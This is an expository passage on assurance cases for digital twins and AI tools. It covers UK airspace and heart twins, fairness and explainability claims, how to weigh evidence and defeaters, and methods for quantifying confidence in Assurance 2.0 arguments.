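| Trust | Security | Protection of personal data, infrastructure and commercial interests |
| | Openness | As much openness as security allows |
| | Quality | Data good enough for the purpose |
| Function | Federation | Connection to other twins through common standards |
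| | Curation | Clear ownership, governance and regulation |
| | Evolution | Adaptation as technology and society change |

Neither fairness nor explainability appears in the list, although Bolton and colleagues want inclusive social outcomes and a fair sharing of value. A planning note, TRIC-DT and Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance*, links fairness to public good and federation, and explainability to insight and openness. Some of these links are weak. Hospitals could share data through a common standard and still have few records of a minority group, and publishing a twin's source code would not explain a prediction to a patient. The original definition also excluded realistic representations of people, so the principles give little guidance on what a twin's developers owe the person it represents.

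The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins project (TEA-DT) tried to turn the principles into assurance cases. The Alan Turing Institute led it, with the University of York, a UK government unit and the Digital Twin Hub, a network for people who work on twins. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins* (Burr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the workshops and survey identified different goals in different fields: explainability in health care, accuracy in environmental modelling and safety in infrastructure. At a workshop in September 2024, participants applied the TEA method to the quality principle. Digital Twin Hub's *Navigating trust and ethics in the digital twin landscape* reports a lively discussion, but not what claims the participants wrote.

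The project featured two case studies, according to Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins*. One came from the British Antarctic Survey and the other from the Networks of Cardiovascular Digital Twins project (CVD-Net), which Imperial College London leads. UKRI's *Networks of Cardiovascular Digital Twins (CVD-Net)* describes the aim as creating patient twins that continuously take in data and give personalised predictions to inform clinical decisions.

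The survey ran from the end of May to the end of July 2024 and received 50 responses. The Alan Turing Institute's *Survey Methodology and Information* reports that 33 came from the UK, and that seven came from the energy sector and only three from health care. Most respondents rated every Gemini principle very or extremely relevant, but many considered the principles only moderately valuable in practice. One wrote that "it is hard to objectively measure public good". More respondents rated federation "extremely challenging" than any other principle.

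The Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results* also describes how respondents assure their twins:

- 68% do it within their own organisation, mostly without a specialist team, and 6% use an outside provider.
- 64% communicate the results verbally in meetings, and 42% use no structured approach to communicating them.
- 72% work in organisations with no established definition or framework for a trustworthy and ethical twin.
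- 48% thought that a tool for building assurance cases would increase trust in their twins, 38% wanted more information, and 14% saw no value in it.

Most respondents also agreed that they could clearly link their assurance work to higher-level principles. This is hard to reconcile with the 72% and suggests that some were linking their work to principles their organisations had never defined. Support for a tool is weak evidence of demand, because the respondents were volunteers from digital twin networks and the institute that surveyed them was developing such a tool. Even in a random sample of 50, the margin of error on the 48% would be about 14 points.

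### A twin of UK airspace

The fullest published example of an assurance case for a digital twin comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. The project is developing AI agents that direct aircraft, and trains and tests them in a twin of the airspace. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case using the TEA method.

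The goal claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". It covers both the real airspace and the simulated one in which controllers do their basic training. Six context items define the claim's terms.

| Context item | Definition |
|---|---|
| En route UK airspace | The area that London Area Control manages between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, for civil aircraft |
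| UK Basic Training | The practice airspace and simulator that NATS uses to train human controllers, plus some simplified airspaces for the agents |
| Digital twin | Software that represents the airspace, replays past traffic and predicts the paths of aircraft |
| Sufficient fidelity | How realistic the twin is: whether it has all the relevant parts, in enough detail, behaving plausibly |
| Sufficient accuracy | How closely it matches reference data, judged by a suitable measure and threshold |
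| Intended uses | Predicting what would happen if an agent gave a certain instruction, in order to train and test agents |

The last item narrows the claim considerably. NATS might later use the twin to train human controllers or redesign airspace, but this case would not cover those uses. "Sufficient" has no numerical value at this level, just as "acceptably safe" is undefined in the top-level claim of the fuel software example.

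Four strategies divide the claim by following the data through the twin.

| Strategy | What the team has to show | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The cleaned radar, flight plan, instruction and weather data are suitable | The real world |
| Virtual environment | The twin represents and replays these data correctly | The cleaned data |
| Trajectory predictor | The predicted paths are realistic | The replay |
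| AI agents | The agents receive correct information, and experts can assess them | For most measures, experienced human controllers |

Each strategy relies on the one above it, so a predictor could match the replay perfectly and still be wrong about real aircraft if the replay was wrong. But separating the strategies helps the team trace errors. For example, a controller may tell a pilot to descend when ready, and the system may record this as an order to descend now. The simulated aircraft will then descend too early, although the predictor is working correctly.

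The project has data on more than 20 million flights, so nobody can check every instruction against the radio recordings. Instead, the team uses radar data to measure how long pilots waited, and reclassifies the instructions based on that delay. This is sensible, but a reviewer should check how the team tests the predictor. If the test gives the predictor the measured delay, it will perform better than in live use, where nobody knows in advance how long a pilot will wait.

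The project has recently gained access to live data and plans to run the twin alongside real operations, without controlling them. The twin will then use weather forecasts instead of corrected historical records, so the team will have to measure how much accuracy it loses. Keane and colleagues also want automatic warnings when data arrive late or conditions move outside the range the twin was built for. They acknowledge the more fundamental problem that checks against live data measure only how accurate the twin has been. A team could extrapolate from recent performance to estimate how accurate it will be next, but would have to justify doing so.

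### Following one claim: Boeing 737-800s in descent

One property claim about the trajectory predictor is that it quantifies uncertainty with sufficient accuracy and fidelity. The assurance case divides this claim by manoeuvre and then by aircraft type, down to a claim that the predictor captures the relevant distributions for descending Boeing 737-800s.

The industry's standard model, BADA, calculates the rate of climb from the forces on an aircraft. In simplified form,

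rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × true airspeed ÷ (mass × gravity) × correction factors

When drag exceeds thrust, the rate is negative and the aircraft descends. BADA gives only one path for each type of aircraft from a given height. Real descents vary, partly because controllers do not know an aircraft's mass or how quickly its pilot will respond.

Bluebird's predictor keeps the equation but varies the drag and airspeed from flight to flight. The drag at altitude h is

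D(h) = μ(h) + Σ αᵢ φᵢ(h)

Here μ is the average drag curve for that type of aircraft, each φᵢ is a typical way flights depart from the average, and each weight αᵢ determines how strongly a particular flight departs in that way. The team fits a probability distribution to the weights from past flights. To simulate a 737, the software draws a set of weights at random and solves the equation. Repeating this produces a range of plausible descents.

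As evidence, the team compares the simulated descents with real ones that it did not use for training. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other.

| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
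| Airspeed, upper part of descent | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed, lower part of descent | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent, upper part | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent, lower part | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to the bottom of the descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

The last row means that the proportion of simulated descents already finished differs from the real proportion by up to about 16 percentage points. Keane and colleagues do not say whether this is good enough, and they set no fixed threshold for failure because a suitable value depends on the type of aircraft and the data available. For now they judge the predictor by whether the distributions look similar and whether the model is improving. But if no result would count as a failure, the figures cannot establish that the predictor is "sufficiently" accurate.

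The team could derive a threshold from how the twin will be used. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute covers 1,060 feet in 31.8 seconds, slightly more than the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that controllers normally maintain. The 31.8 seconds is a difference between distributions, not an error about any one flight, so it does not mean that simulated aircraft would collide. But the calculation suggests that half a minute is a large discrepancy for training an agent to separate aircraft, and perhaps a small one for estimating next year's traffic.

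The distributions could also match well even if predictions for individual flights were wrong. For example, if the simulator gave heavy aircraft the descents of light ones and vice versa, the overall distribution might still look right. Keane and colleagues therefore propose a separate calibration test, in which the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the predictions should contain the real value 95% of the time. It also matters when the data were collected. The training flights date from July to September 2019, and if the test flights come from the same months, the results provide little evidence of how the simulator performs in winter.

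The part of the twin that generates artificial traffic for the agents to practise on has a much stricter threshold. It uses a large language model, such as GPT-5, which must score 100% on tests of whether it produces the number of aircraft, routes and interactions requested. In one test, the team varies the number of aircraft from 2 to 30, keeps the other settings fixed, and averages the results over ten artificial sectors of airspace. GPT-5 comes close to 100% unaided, and reaches it when software identifies its errors and lets it try again.

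This threshold makes it possible to fail the test, but passing supports only a modest claim. The prompts come from carefully prepared templates, and the software that corrects the model uses the same benchmarks as the test. A scenario can also satisfy every request and look nothing like real traffic, so the team needs a separate comparison with real data. For more complicated requests, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path, the authors propose asking human controllers to rate the results. The authors would write a separate claim for each language model, so evidence about GPT-5 would not carry over to its replacement.

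### Where the objectives come from

Keane and colleagues could draw most of these requirements from guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in 2024. It covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2), and contains draft objectives and suggested ways of meeting them. The Civil Aviation Authority, not EASA, regulates air traffic control in the UK, but Keane and colleagues expect its guidance to be similar.

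The level of automation and the type of user determine which objectives apply. The assurance case uses only the applicable objectives that bear on accuracy and fidelity. Most documentation requirements become part of the case's context, and testing requirements become property claims.

| What EASA wants | Claim about the twin | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and representative data | The radar data cover the airspace and situations in scope | Divide the range of conditions into cells and check that each contains enough flights |
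| Separate data for training and testing | The predictor's average path matches real flights | Smaller errors than BADA on flights not used for training |
| A measure of uncertainty | The predicted range reflects real variation | The distribution and calibration tests described above |
| A warning outside the intended conditions | The twin can alert agents when its predictions are no longer reliable | Monitoring of live data against preset limits |

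The guidance is least helpful with the newest parts of the project. It does not cover traffic scenarios generated by a language model, so the team had to choose its own benchmarks. The AI agents fall between Level 2 and Level 3 (advanced automation), so the guidance only partly covers them. Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration consider systems that learn in real time to be incompatible with current certification.

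The authors describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it has to meet, and they do not claim that the twin is "assured for its intended use case". They also leave out parts of EASA's guidance on ethics, security, safety and explainability, which would belong to a larger case.

Explainability is still included, because one property claim is that the agents can explain their plans. Controllers assess the agents partly on planning, so the display shows an agent's intended route and circles the aircraft that influenced its decision. Excluding safety is reasonable while the twin is used only for research. But an agent could learn habits from errors in the twin, such as relying on simulated pilots who always respond promptly, and carry them into real operations. Keane and colleagues assume they can assure the twin separately from each agent, but concede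 that the combination may behave in ways that testing the parts would not reveal. They say operational use would require a safety argument with stricter thresholds, based on extreme errors instead of averages.

### A fairness claim about a heart twin

Dividing the accuracy claim by type of aircraft is much like dividing a fairness claim by patient group. If the team has data on too few flights by a rare jet, it can declare that jet outside the twin's scope, and controllers will handle it as they do now. A hospital could refuse to use a heart twin for patients from groups that are scarce in the training data. This would protect them from poor predictions but deny them the twin's benefits, so the hospital would have to justify the exclusion in its fairness case.

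*Realising the digital twin* (Burr, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical digital twin of the heart of a 58-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The twin takes in data from a wearable monitor, ultrasound scans and blood tests. One part simulates blood flow, and a machine-learning model predicts when the heartbeat will become irregular. A cardiologist could try a drug or procedure on the virtual heart before treating the patient.

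Suppose that 90% of the patients in the training data are men. This could matter, because researchers quoted by DIGIT found in a study of heart twins across a population that gender can affect heart function. The twin might still pass Bluebird's calibration test. If its 95% ranges contain the true value for 97% of 900 men and 77% of 100 women, the overall result is

(873 + 77) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

The hospital would therefore need calibration results for men and women separately, with enough women to make the comparison informative.

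A twin also adapts to its patient, so its fairness can change over time. In a simple model, the twin's estimate combines the average from the training data with n readings from the patient:

estimate = [n ÷ (n + 10)] × patient's average + [10 ÷ (n + 10)] × training average

Suppose the training average for some heart measurement is 60 and a woman's true value is 70. With no readings, the twin's estimate is 60 and the error is 10. The error falls to 5 after 10 readings and to 2 after 40. A patient who wears the monitor every day soon has a fairly accurate twin, whatever the training data. The error lasts longest for women who send few readings, perhaps because they cannot afford a suitable phone or find the device uncomfortable. If the hospital tests the twin only on patients who have used it for six months, it will leave out many of these women.

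The twin's predictions can also affect its future training data. If it underestimates women's risk, cardiologists may order fewer scans for women and find fewer problems, producing records that seem to confirm the low estimate. Burr and colleagues warn that a twin that keeps learning could amplify bias in this way and make it harder to detect. The hospital could guard against this by scanning a random sample of patients on a fixed schedule, whatever the twin predicts, and keeping their results out of the training data.

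Bluebird's four strategies suggest how to organise the rest of the argument.

| Part of the twin | A fairness claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Women's readings are as complete as men's | Hours of usable recording by sex, including for patients who stopped using the monitor |
| Virtual heart | The default anatomy is no less realistic for women | A comparison with scans, by sex |
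| Predictor | Errors and calibration differ by less than a stated limit | Tests on new patients and established users, by sex |
| Clinical use | Women are as likely to receive treatment that would help them | Referrals, treatments and outcomes, including for patients without a twin |

Predictions about treatment are particularly hard to test. If the twin recommends a procedure over a drug and the patient has the procedure, nobody will find out what the drug would have done for her. It is similarly hard to test predictions about instructions that air traffic controllers never gave, but there are millions of comparable flights to use as evidence. A randomised trial could show whether the heart twin's advice improves results for women on average, but it could not confirm the prediction for one woman, which is what the twin is built to provide.

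### What an explanation of the twin would have to include

A digital twin's moving, coloured image of a patient's heart looks like a scan, but the software may have inferred parts of it from other people's data. An explainability case should therefore include a claim that cardiologists can tell the measured parts from the inferred ones. They also need to know when the twin last received data, how uncertain the prediction is, and whether the training data included enough similar patients.

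To test this, the hospital could show cardiologists several twins, including some in which the software inferred an important region, and ask which findings they would confirm with another scan before operating. If they trust the inferred regions as much as the measured ones, the display is misleading, even if all its labels are correct.

The hospital would also need to test the explanations for the twin's recommendations. The blood-flow simulation has a physical mechanism that an expert can examine, but the machine-learning part may not. Keane and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations for their agents, such as that an aircraft would not have had to turn if another had been higher. A cardiologist might learn that the twin would have recommended the drug if the patient's heart chamber had been smaller. The developers can check this by changing the measurement and running the twin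 again. This would confirm that the explanation is faithful to the twin, but not that the twin represents the heart accurately.

### Promise and deployment in health care

Few of these tests would be possible today with a patient's twin in an ordinary hospital. Burr and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on the ethical, legal and social issues of healthcare twins and found that many of the predicted benefits and risks are speculative. They compared nine common promises with current health care and judged the gap large for five of them: combining data from different sources, giving everyone access, predicting disease years ahead, monitoring patients continuously and gaining regulatory approval. They rated the gap medium for the other four, which include personalised treatment and lower costs. The ratings are their own judgements and are not entirely consistent, since they later call the gap for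 personalised medicine "high".

Evidence for one kind of digital twin can end up being used to support another. Burr and colleagues trace reports of "900 percent cost savings" and a 61% fall in emergency calls to twins of hospital operations, not twins of patients, so neither figure would belong in an assurance case for a heart twin. The first figure presumably measures something other than savings, such as return on investment, because savings can't exceed 100% of a cost.

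Continuous monitoring also depends on what patients do at home. One paper in the review reports that up to half of families lost or damaged inhalers that automatically recorded children's use of asthma medication. If heart monitors were lost or damaged as often, many patients would have a twin based mostly on other people's data.

Explainability was a minor theme in the reviewed papers, but TEA-DT's participants identified it as a goal for health care. The search method may explain the difference, since it favoured technical databases and covered only work that used the term "digital twin".

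Regulators in Britain, the United States and Canada have issued principles for predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies the changes it plans to make to a machine-learning device after approval and how it will validate them. A heart twin may recalibrate itself daily for each patient, so its manufacturer could not list every change in advance. The manufacturer could instead set limits on how far the twin may change without a new test, and state what happens to the patient's care when the twin exceeds them.

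## Judging how far the evidence supports the claim

An assurance case can have a document attached to every claim and still be weak. The file for the hospital triage tool might contain minutes of a patient panel, a table of error rates, a consultant's letter and a year of monitoring reports. A reviewer has to decide what each document supports, and how strongly.

Burr and Leslie borrow some tests from the law of evidence. An item must be relevant to the claim and material, meaning it could affect the verdict, so a team need not document a fact that nobody disputes. They add that evidence depends partly on its audience, since a reviewer who trusts the developers may take their word where an outside auditor would want documents. A hospital would be wise to write for the least trusting reader with something at stake, such as a patients' group.

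### Five kinds of evidence

Most evidence in ethical assurance cases is of five kinds. A reviewer can ask whether each item bears on the claim (relevance), whether there is enough of it (sufficiency), whether it could be wrong for the same reason as the other evidence (independence), and whether it still describes the system in use (currency).

| Evidence | Relevance | Sufficiency | Independence | Currency |
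|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process records, such as minutes | Strong for what the team did, weak for what resulted | Do they record dissent and what changed? | The team usually wrote them | Later decisions may have skipped the procedure |
| Test results | Strong if the test measures the harm in the claim | Enough people in the smallest group? | Two tests on the same records share their errors | They cover only the version tested |
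| Testimony from affected people | Can reveal harms that nobody measured | One account can reveal a problem, but not how common it is | People from one support group may have had similar experiences | They may have used an earlier version |
| Expert judgement | Does the expertise match the claim? | Reasons, or only a verdict? | Who pays the experts, and did they all read the same report? | Clinical practice changes |
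| Monitoring in use | Real patients and staff | Rare harms may take years to appear | The staff who use the tool may also record the outcomes | Good until the next change |

It is easy to overlook whether pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose two tests each have a 20% chance of missing a real gap between groups. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If both rely on the same faulty records, they could both miss it 20% of the time, and the second test would add nothing.

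Rushby, who wanted every step of an argument to be deductive, has since worked with Robin Bloomfield of the consultancy Adelard to develop Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of the method. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) advises a team to look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, given what the team already knows. After one successful test on hospital records, a second success on the same records would be unsurprising. A review of deaths by outside clinicians would be more informative.

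They also retell a story from the Second World War that applies to testimony. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour, because aircraft with badly damaged engines had not returned. A hospital makes the same mistake if it surveys only patients who completed their treatment.

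A year without a complaint of discrimination is, by itself, only modest evidence that a system is fair. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is about 50%. Complaints are also an incomplete record of discrimination, because many people with good reason to complain never do.

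### A procedure offered as proof of an outcome

The most common weak step in an ethical case is probably the one from a procedure to a result, such as arguing that a tool treats patients fairly because a diverse team met. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against such steps by separating a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For example, whoever writes the case has to justify moving from the measured claim "We reviewed the requirements" to the useful claim "The requirements correctly describe what the system should do".

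For the triage tool, the measured claim might be that 12 people, including six patients, met four times to examine the training data. The useful claim is that the data do not understate illness among poorer patients. To connect the two claims, the team would have to explain how the panel could have detected understated illness and what the team did in response.

Compound claims make the gap between evidence and claim harder to see, because evidence can make the whole claim more probable without supporting every part of it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still 1 in 2. Similarly, if a team claims that it consulted a panel and minimised bias, minutes support only the claim that it consulted the panel.

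A reviewer can estimate the strength of evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several measures of this kind, including one that the statistician I. J. Good used in wartime codebreaking:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

Suppose that 90% of teams with fair tools hold diverse meetings, and so do 80% of teams with unfair ones. Such meetings are then only about 1.1 times as likely when the tool is fair, so learning of them would raise a reviewer's confidence that the tool is fair from 50% to 53%. If fair tools pass a certain test 90% of the time and unfair ones only 20%, a pass is 4.5 times as likely when the tool is fair, and it would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 82%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but a rough guess is enough to identify evidence that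 would look much the same whether or not the tool is fair.

Process records are good evidence for claims about process. For example, only a record of deliberation, not an error rate, can support the claim that patients had a say in choosing the fairness metric. Process records can also be evidence about outcomes, but a record that the panel found a fault and the team corrected it is stronger evidence than a record that the panel met.

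### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) compare defeaters, the reasons to doubt a case, to the hazards of a physical system. Engineers search for hazards systematically and log them, and Bloomfield and Rushby want developers of assurance cases to do the same with doubts, partly to counter confirmation bias.

Anyone who doubts part of an Assurance 2.0 case attaches the doubt to the diagram, and the claim it affects then counts as unsupported until somebody investigates. The investigation can end in three ways:

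- The team refutes the defeater and keeps the refutation on file for later reviewers.
- The defeater turns out to be right, and the team changes the argument or the system.
- The team accepts it as a residual doubt, after arguing that the risk is too small to matter.

A defeater that turns out to be right usually leaves a claim unsupported rather than false, as when engineers have tested the wrong valve. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) also allows for a style of argument in which the team starts from "the tool is unfair" and tries to refute every reason for believing it.

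Take the claim that the triage tool's rate of missed patients is less than 5 percentage points higher for the most deprived districts than for the rest of the city. In last year's records, the gap was 1 point, with a margin of error of 3. Here are three invented defeaters:

| Defeater | Investigation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff overlook deterioration in poorer patients, so the records understate the misses | Outside clinicians read a random sample of full patient histories | They find unrecorded deterioration about equally often in both groups, which refutes the defeater |
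| Of 12 incident reports about missed patients, nine concern the deprived districts, which account for a third of the patients who deteriorate | The hospital examines the nine cases | Most of these patients came to a walk-in desk where staff often left the breathing rate blank, so the defeater stands |
| The hospital judges deprivation by home address, so the test left out homeless patients | The hospital counts them | There are about 40 a year, too few to test |

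The incident reports contradict the claim. If the tool missed both groups equally often, there would be only about a 1 in 260 chance that nine or more of the 12 reports would concern the deprived districts. The test did not reveal the problem because it used records that staff had completed later. The hospital has to require staff to record the breathing rate, then repeat the test with the readings available when patients arrived.

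The doubt about the homeless patients is harder to judge. Under Assurance 2.0, the team judges a residual doubt by how likely they are to be wrong about it and how bad the consequences could be. They must remove significant doubts but can leave minor ones if there are few enough (ten might be acceptable, but not 100). Dismissing the forty homeless patients because they are so few beside tens of thousands of others would repeat the kind of exclusion a fairness case should detect. The hospital could limit the claim to patients with a recorded address and have a nurse assess the others without the score.

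Assurance 2.0 leaves such thresholds to its users, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out after applying the method to a published argument that a developer would detect within a day every novel cyberattack using its model. The argument includes a defeater (a reason for doubt) against its evidence, but doesn't specify whether the developer would resolve the doubt or accept it.

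### What a single number hides

A regulator may want to know how confident the team is overall. Suppose that a goal claim needs ten sub-claims to be true and the team is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If nobody knows how they depend on one another, the guaranteed minimum is

1 − (10 × 0.05) = 50%

If ten sub-claims are each judged 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how they are related. It is 50% if no two are ever false together, because the ten 5% doubts then add up without overlapping. It is 95% if all ten are always true or false together.

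In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either calculation for general use, although they once proposed both. The results fall as the number of claims rises, almost regardless of the argument's content. A team could raise its score from 60% to 63% by deleting one of the ten sub-claims, such as the one about disabled patients.

Their new method depends on why the authors divided the claim. If two different checks support the same claim, with doubts of 5% and 10%, the doubts multiply to 0.5% and confidence rises to 99.5%. The team then multiplies this by its confidence that the checks are independent and adequate. If that is 90%, the result is just under 90%, so the second check has not raised confidence above the 95% from the better check alone.

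For claims about separate hazards, they use an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. This would be a poor way to combine claims about groups of patients. Suppose a team is 95% confident the tool is fair to a majority with 90% of the weight, and 50% confident it is fair to a minority with the other 10%. The weighted average is 90.5%, but the probability that the tool is fair to both groups cannot exceed 50%.

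In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested 12 earlier methods. Proponents had usually offered one example with a plausible answer, so Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and got implausible answers from nine of the methods. In one example, they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% averaged 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten, each at 95%, raised the average to 90.9%.

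Bloomfield and Rushby answer that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the logic, so a case with an almost certainly incomplete hazard list would never reach the calculation. They call the splitting example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence to support it. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend mostly on the reviewers' judgement.

Another reply is to stop compressing confidence into one number. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give every claim and item of evidence three values that add up to 1. With r observations for a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are

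belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 observations for the claim and 49 against it, belief and disbelief are 0.49 each and uncertainty is 0.02. A single probability would normally be 50% in both cases, even though the first team has no evidence and the second has strong evidence in both directions.

"Compositional" means that a claim's values are calculated by fixed rules from the values of the parts that support it. The rules depend on whether the parts are all necessary, are alternatives, or are several sources of evidence for one claim. Each inference step also has its own values, so a weak step lowers belief in the claim even if the evidence is excellent. In a small worked example, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21. When Herd and colleagues set all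 the evidence to complete belief, belief in the top claim rose only to 0.86, because they had assigned some doubt to the inference steps.

This makes the source of a low score easier to find, but some of the rules assume independent evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. Larger arguments also require people to supply more judgements. Neither this work nor Bloomfield and Rushby's includes the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway wanted. A hospital could therefore use the numbers to find weak points, but it should not approve a tool just because the tool scored above 0.8.

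### Whether a value judgement can have a probability

We can sensibly assign a probability to the claim that the gap in missed patients is under 5 points. The meaning of "we are 80% confident that the tool is fair" is less clear, because the remaining 20% could combine three different doubts.

| Doubt | Example | Can evidence reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| About the facts | Is the gap under 5 points? | Yes, with more patients or better records |
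| About coverage | Do the sub-claims include every group and harm that the goal claim covers? | Partly: a wider search can find omissions but cannot prove that none remain |
| About what fairness means | Should the hospital equalise missed patients or false alarms? | Only indirectly, by informing people about the consequences |

Assurance 2.0 addresses coverage with a side-claim, which states explicitly that the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. Fairness has no agreed list of harms, so the side-claim depends heavily on who took part in the search for them.

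A person can be 70% sure of a moral view. If a colleague is only 30% sure of it, the two may have the same information but different priorities, and averaging them to 50% would describe neither. Voting does not solve this, because if 600 people choose equal false negative rates and 400 choose something else, the 60% measures support for equal rates, not the probability that they are fair. Putting the votes into Herd and colleagues' formulas would give an uncertainty of only 0.002, as if the question were almost settled.

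The team can at least check whether the disagreement matters by testing the tool under both definitions. If the tool meets the limits under both, the parties can approve it for different reasons. If it meets them under only one, somebody has to choose between the definitions, and the assurance case should present that choice as a decision rather than a finding with a percentage.

This also limits how far Assurance 2.0 can apply to ethics. It requires that no credible new information would change the decision, whereas Burr and Leslie expect stakeholders to challenge even the goal of a case. A hospital could apply the Assurance 2.0 standard to the facts and leave the choice of values open to challenge.

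### When a case goes out of date

Evidence can lose its value when a system's requirements change, even if nobody finds a mistake in the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that checked its method of marking tests against the previous version of a system, before the requirements changed slightly. Unless the team can find out how the changes affect the marking, Bloomfield and Rushby count the old check as worth nothing.

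A case should therefore state in advance which events will reopen it. For the triage tool, these might be:

| What changes | Evidence at risk | Trigger for a revision |
|---|---|---|
| The model | All tests of the old version, including those of its explanations | Any update from the supplier |
| The data | Error rates for each group | Missing readings rise above a set share, or the hospital changes its equipment or the way it records diagnoses |
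| The users | Tests of whether nurses understand and overrule the tool | A new site, new training, or a sharp change in how often nurses overrule it |
| The patients | Comparisons between groups | A group's share of patients changes by more than a set amount |
| The law or people's expectations | The definition of fairness in the goal claim | A new legal duty, an upheld complaint, or a scheduled meeting with patients |

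After any of these events, the team should mark the affected claims as unsupported until it has checked them, and decide whether nurses can keep using the tool in the meantime. It need not rewrite the whole case. For example, new equipment at the hospital may invalidate every error rate, but it does not change who sat on the panel that chose the metric.

The speed of withdrawal also matters. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes measuring "invalidation latency", in effect the delay between a change and the withdrawal of whatever depended on the old situation. If a supplier updates the model on 1 March and the hospital suspends its fairness claim on 25 March, the latency is 24 days, during which the claim described a version no longer in use.

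Software can shorten the delay. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while a system runs, to update confidence in the claims they affect. A fairness case could use the rate of missed patients in each district in the same way, although a small group may produce too little data for a quick warning. Such software can adjust confidence only in claims already in the case, so if a patients' group reports a harm that nobody considered, the team has to write a new claim and look for evidence.

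## Stakeholders, independent reviewers and regulators

Affected people have a part in an ethical assurance case because they know of harms that developers miss, and because the case rests on choices about fairness that developers have no special authority to make for them. One patient may be enough to reveal a harm but cannot agree to a definition of fairness for everyone else.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance*, which describes the workshops behind its fairness and explainability patterns, gives an example of a harm that is easy to miss. Some mental health apps record how much people use them, and a developer might treat a drop in use as a sign of deep depression. Users pointed out that it could also mean life outside the app was going well. Some people had recovered partly by staying offline. A team that measured benefit by hours of use would count these recoveries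 as failures, and collecting more of the same data would not correct the mistake.

Burr and colleagues warn that experts who treat risk assessment as a compliance exercise will overlook hazards and lose the chance to build "social license", meaning a community's acceptance of a technology. Burr and Leslie think participation is also necessary for moral legitimacy. Acceptance does not guarantee legitimacy, since most patients might welcome a tool that wrongs a few of them.

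### The workshops on digital mental healthcare

The Alan Turing Institute's *Project Methodology* explains how the researchers chose the participants, all in 2022.

| Group | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| University administrators | Welfare and disability staff at 10 universities, chosen from the UK's top 20 | Gave one-hour interviews, partly about the assurance method |
| Students | 25 people, from 45 who answered an open call | Discussed values and assessed two hypothetical technologies |
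| Regulators, developers and researchers | 30 of the 39 people invited because of their roles | Discussed values, then built assurance cases |
| Users and carers | 20 adults recruited by the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity | Discussed harms and benefits, then judged claims by a fictional developer |

The researchers asked participants which values mattered to them without first showing them the SAFE-D principles. Nearly all the professionals' concerns still fitted the principles, but choice, self-determination and autonomy did not fit well, so both patterns include a claim about users' autonomy. Two requirements described earlier came from users: that teams look beyond legally protected groups, for example to class, and that they state who funded the technology.

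One user's story shows a limit of both patterns. Facing a two-year waiting list for counselling, the user accepted online therapy as "better than nothing". Even a perfect explanation of the software would not have given them a real choice, because they had no other option.

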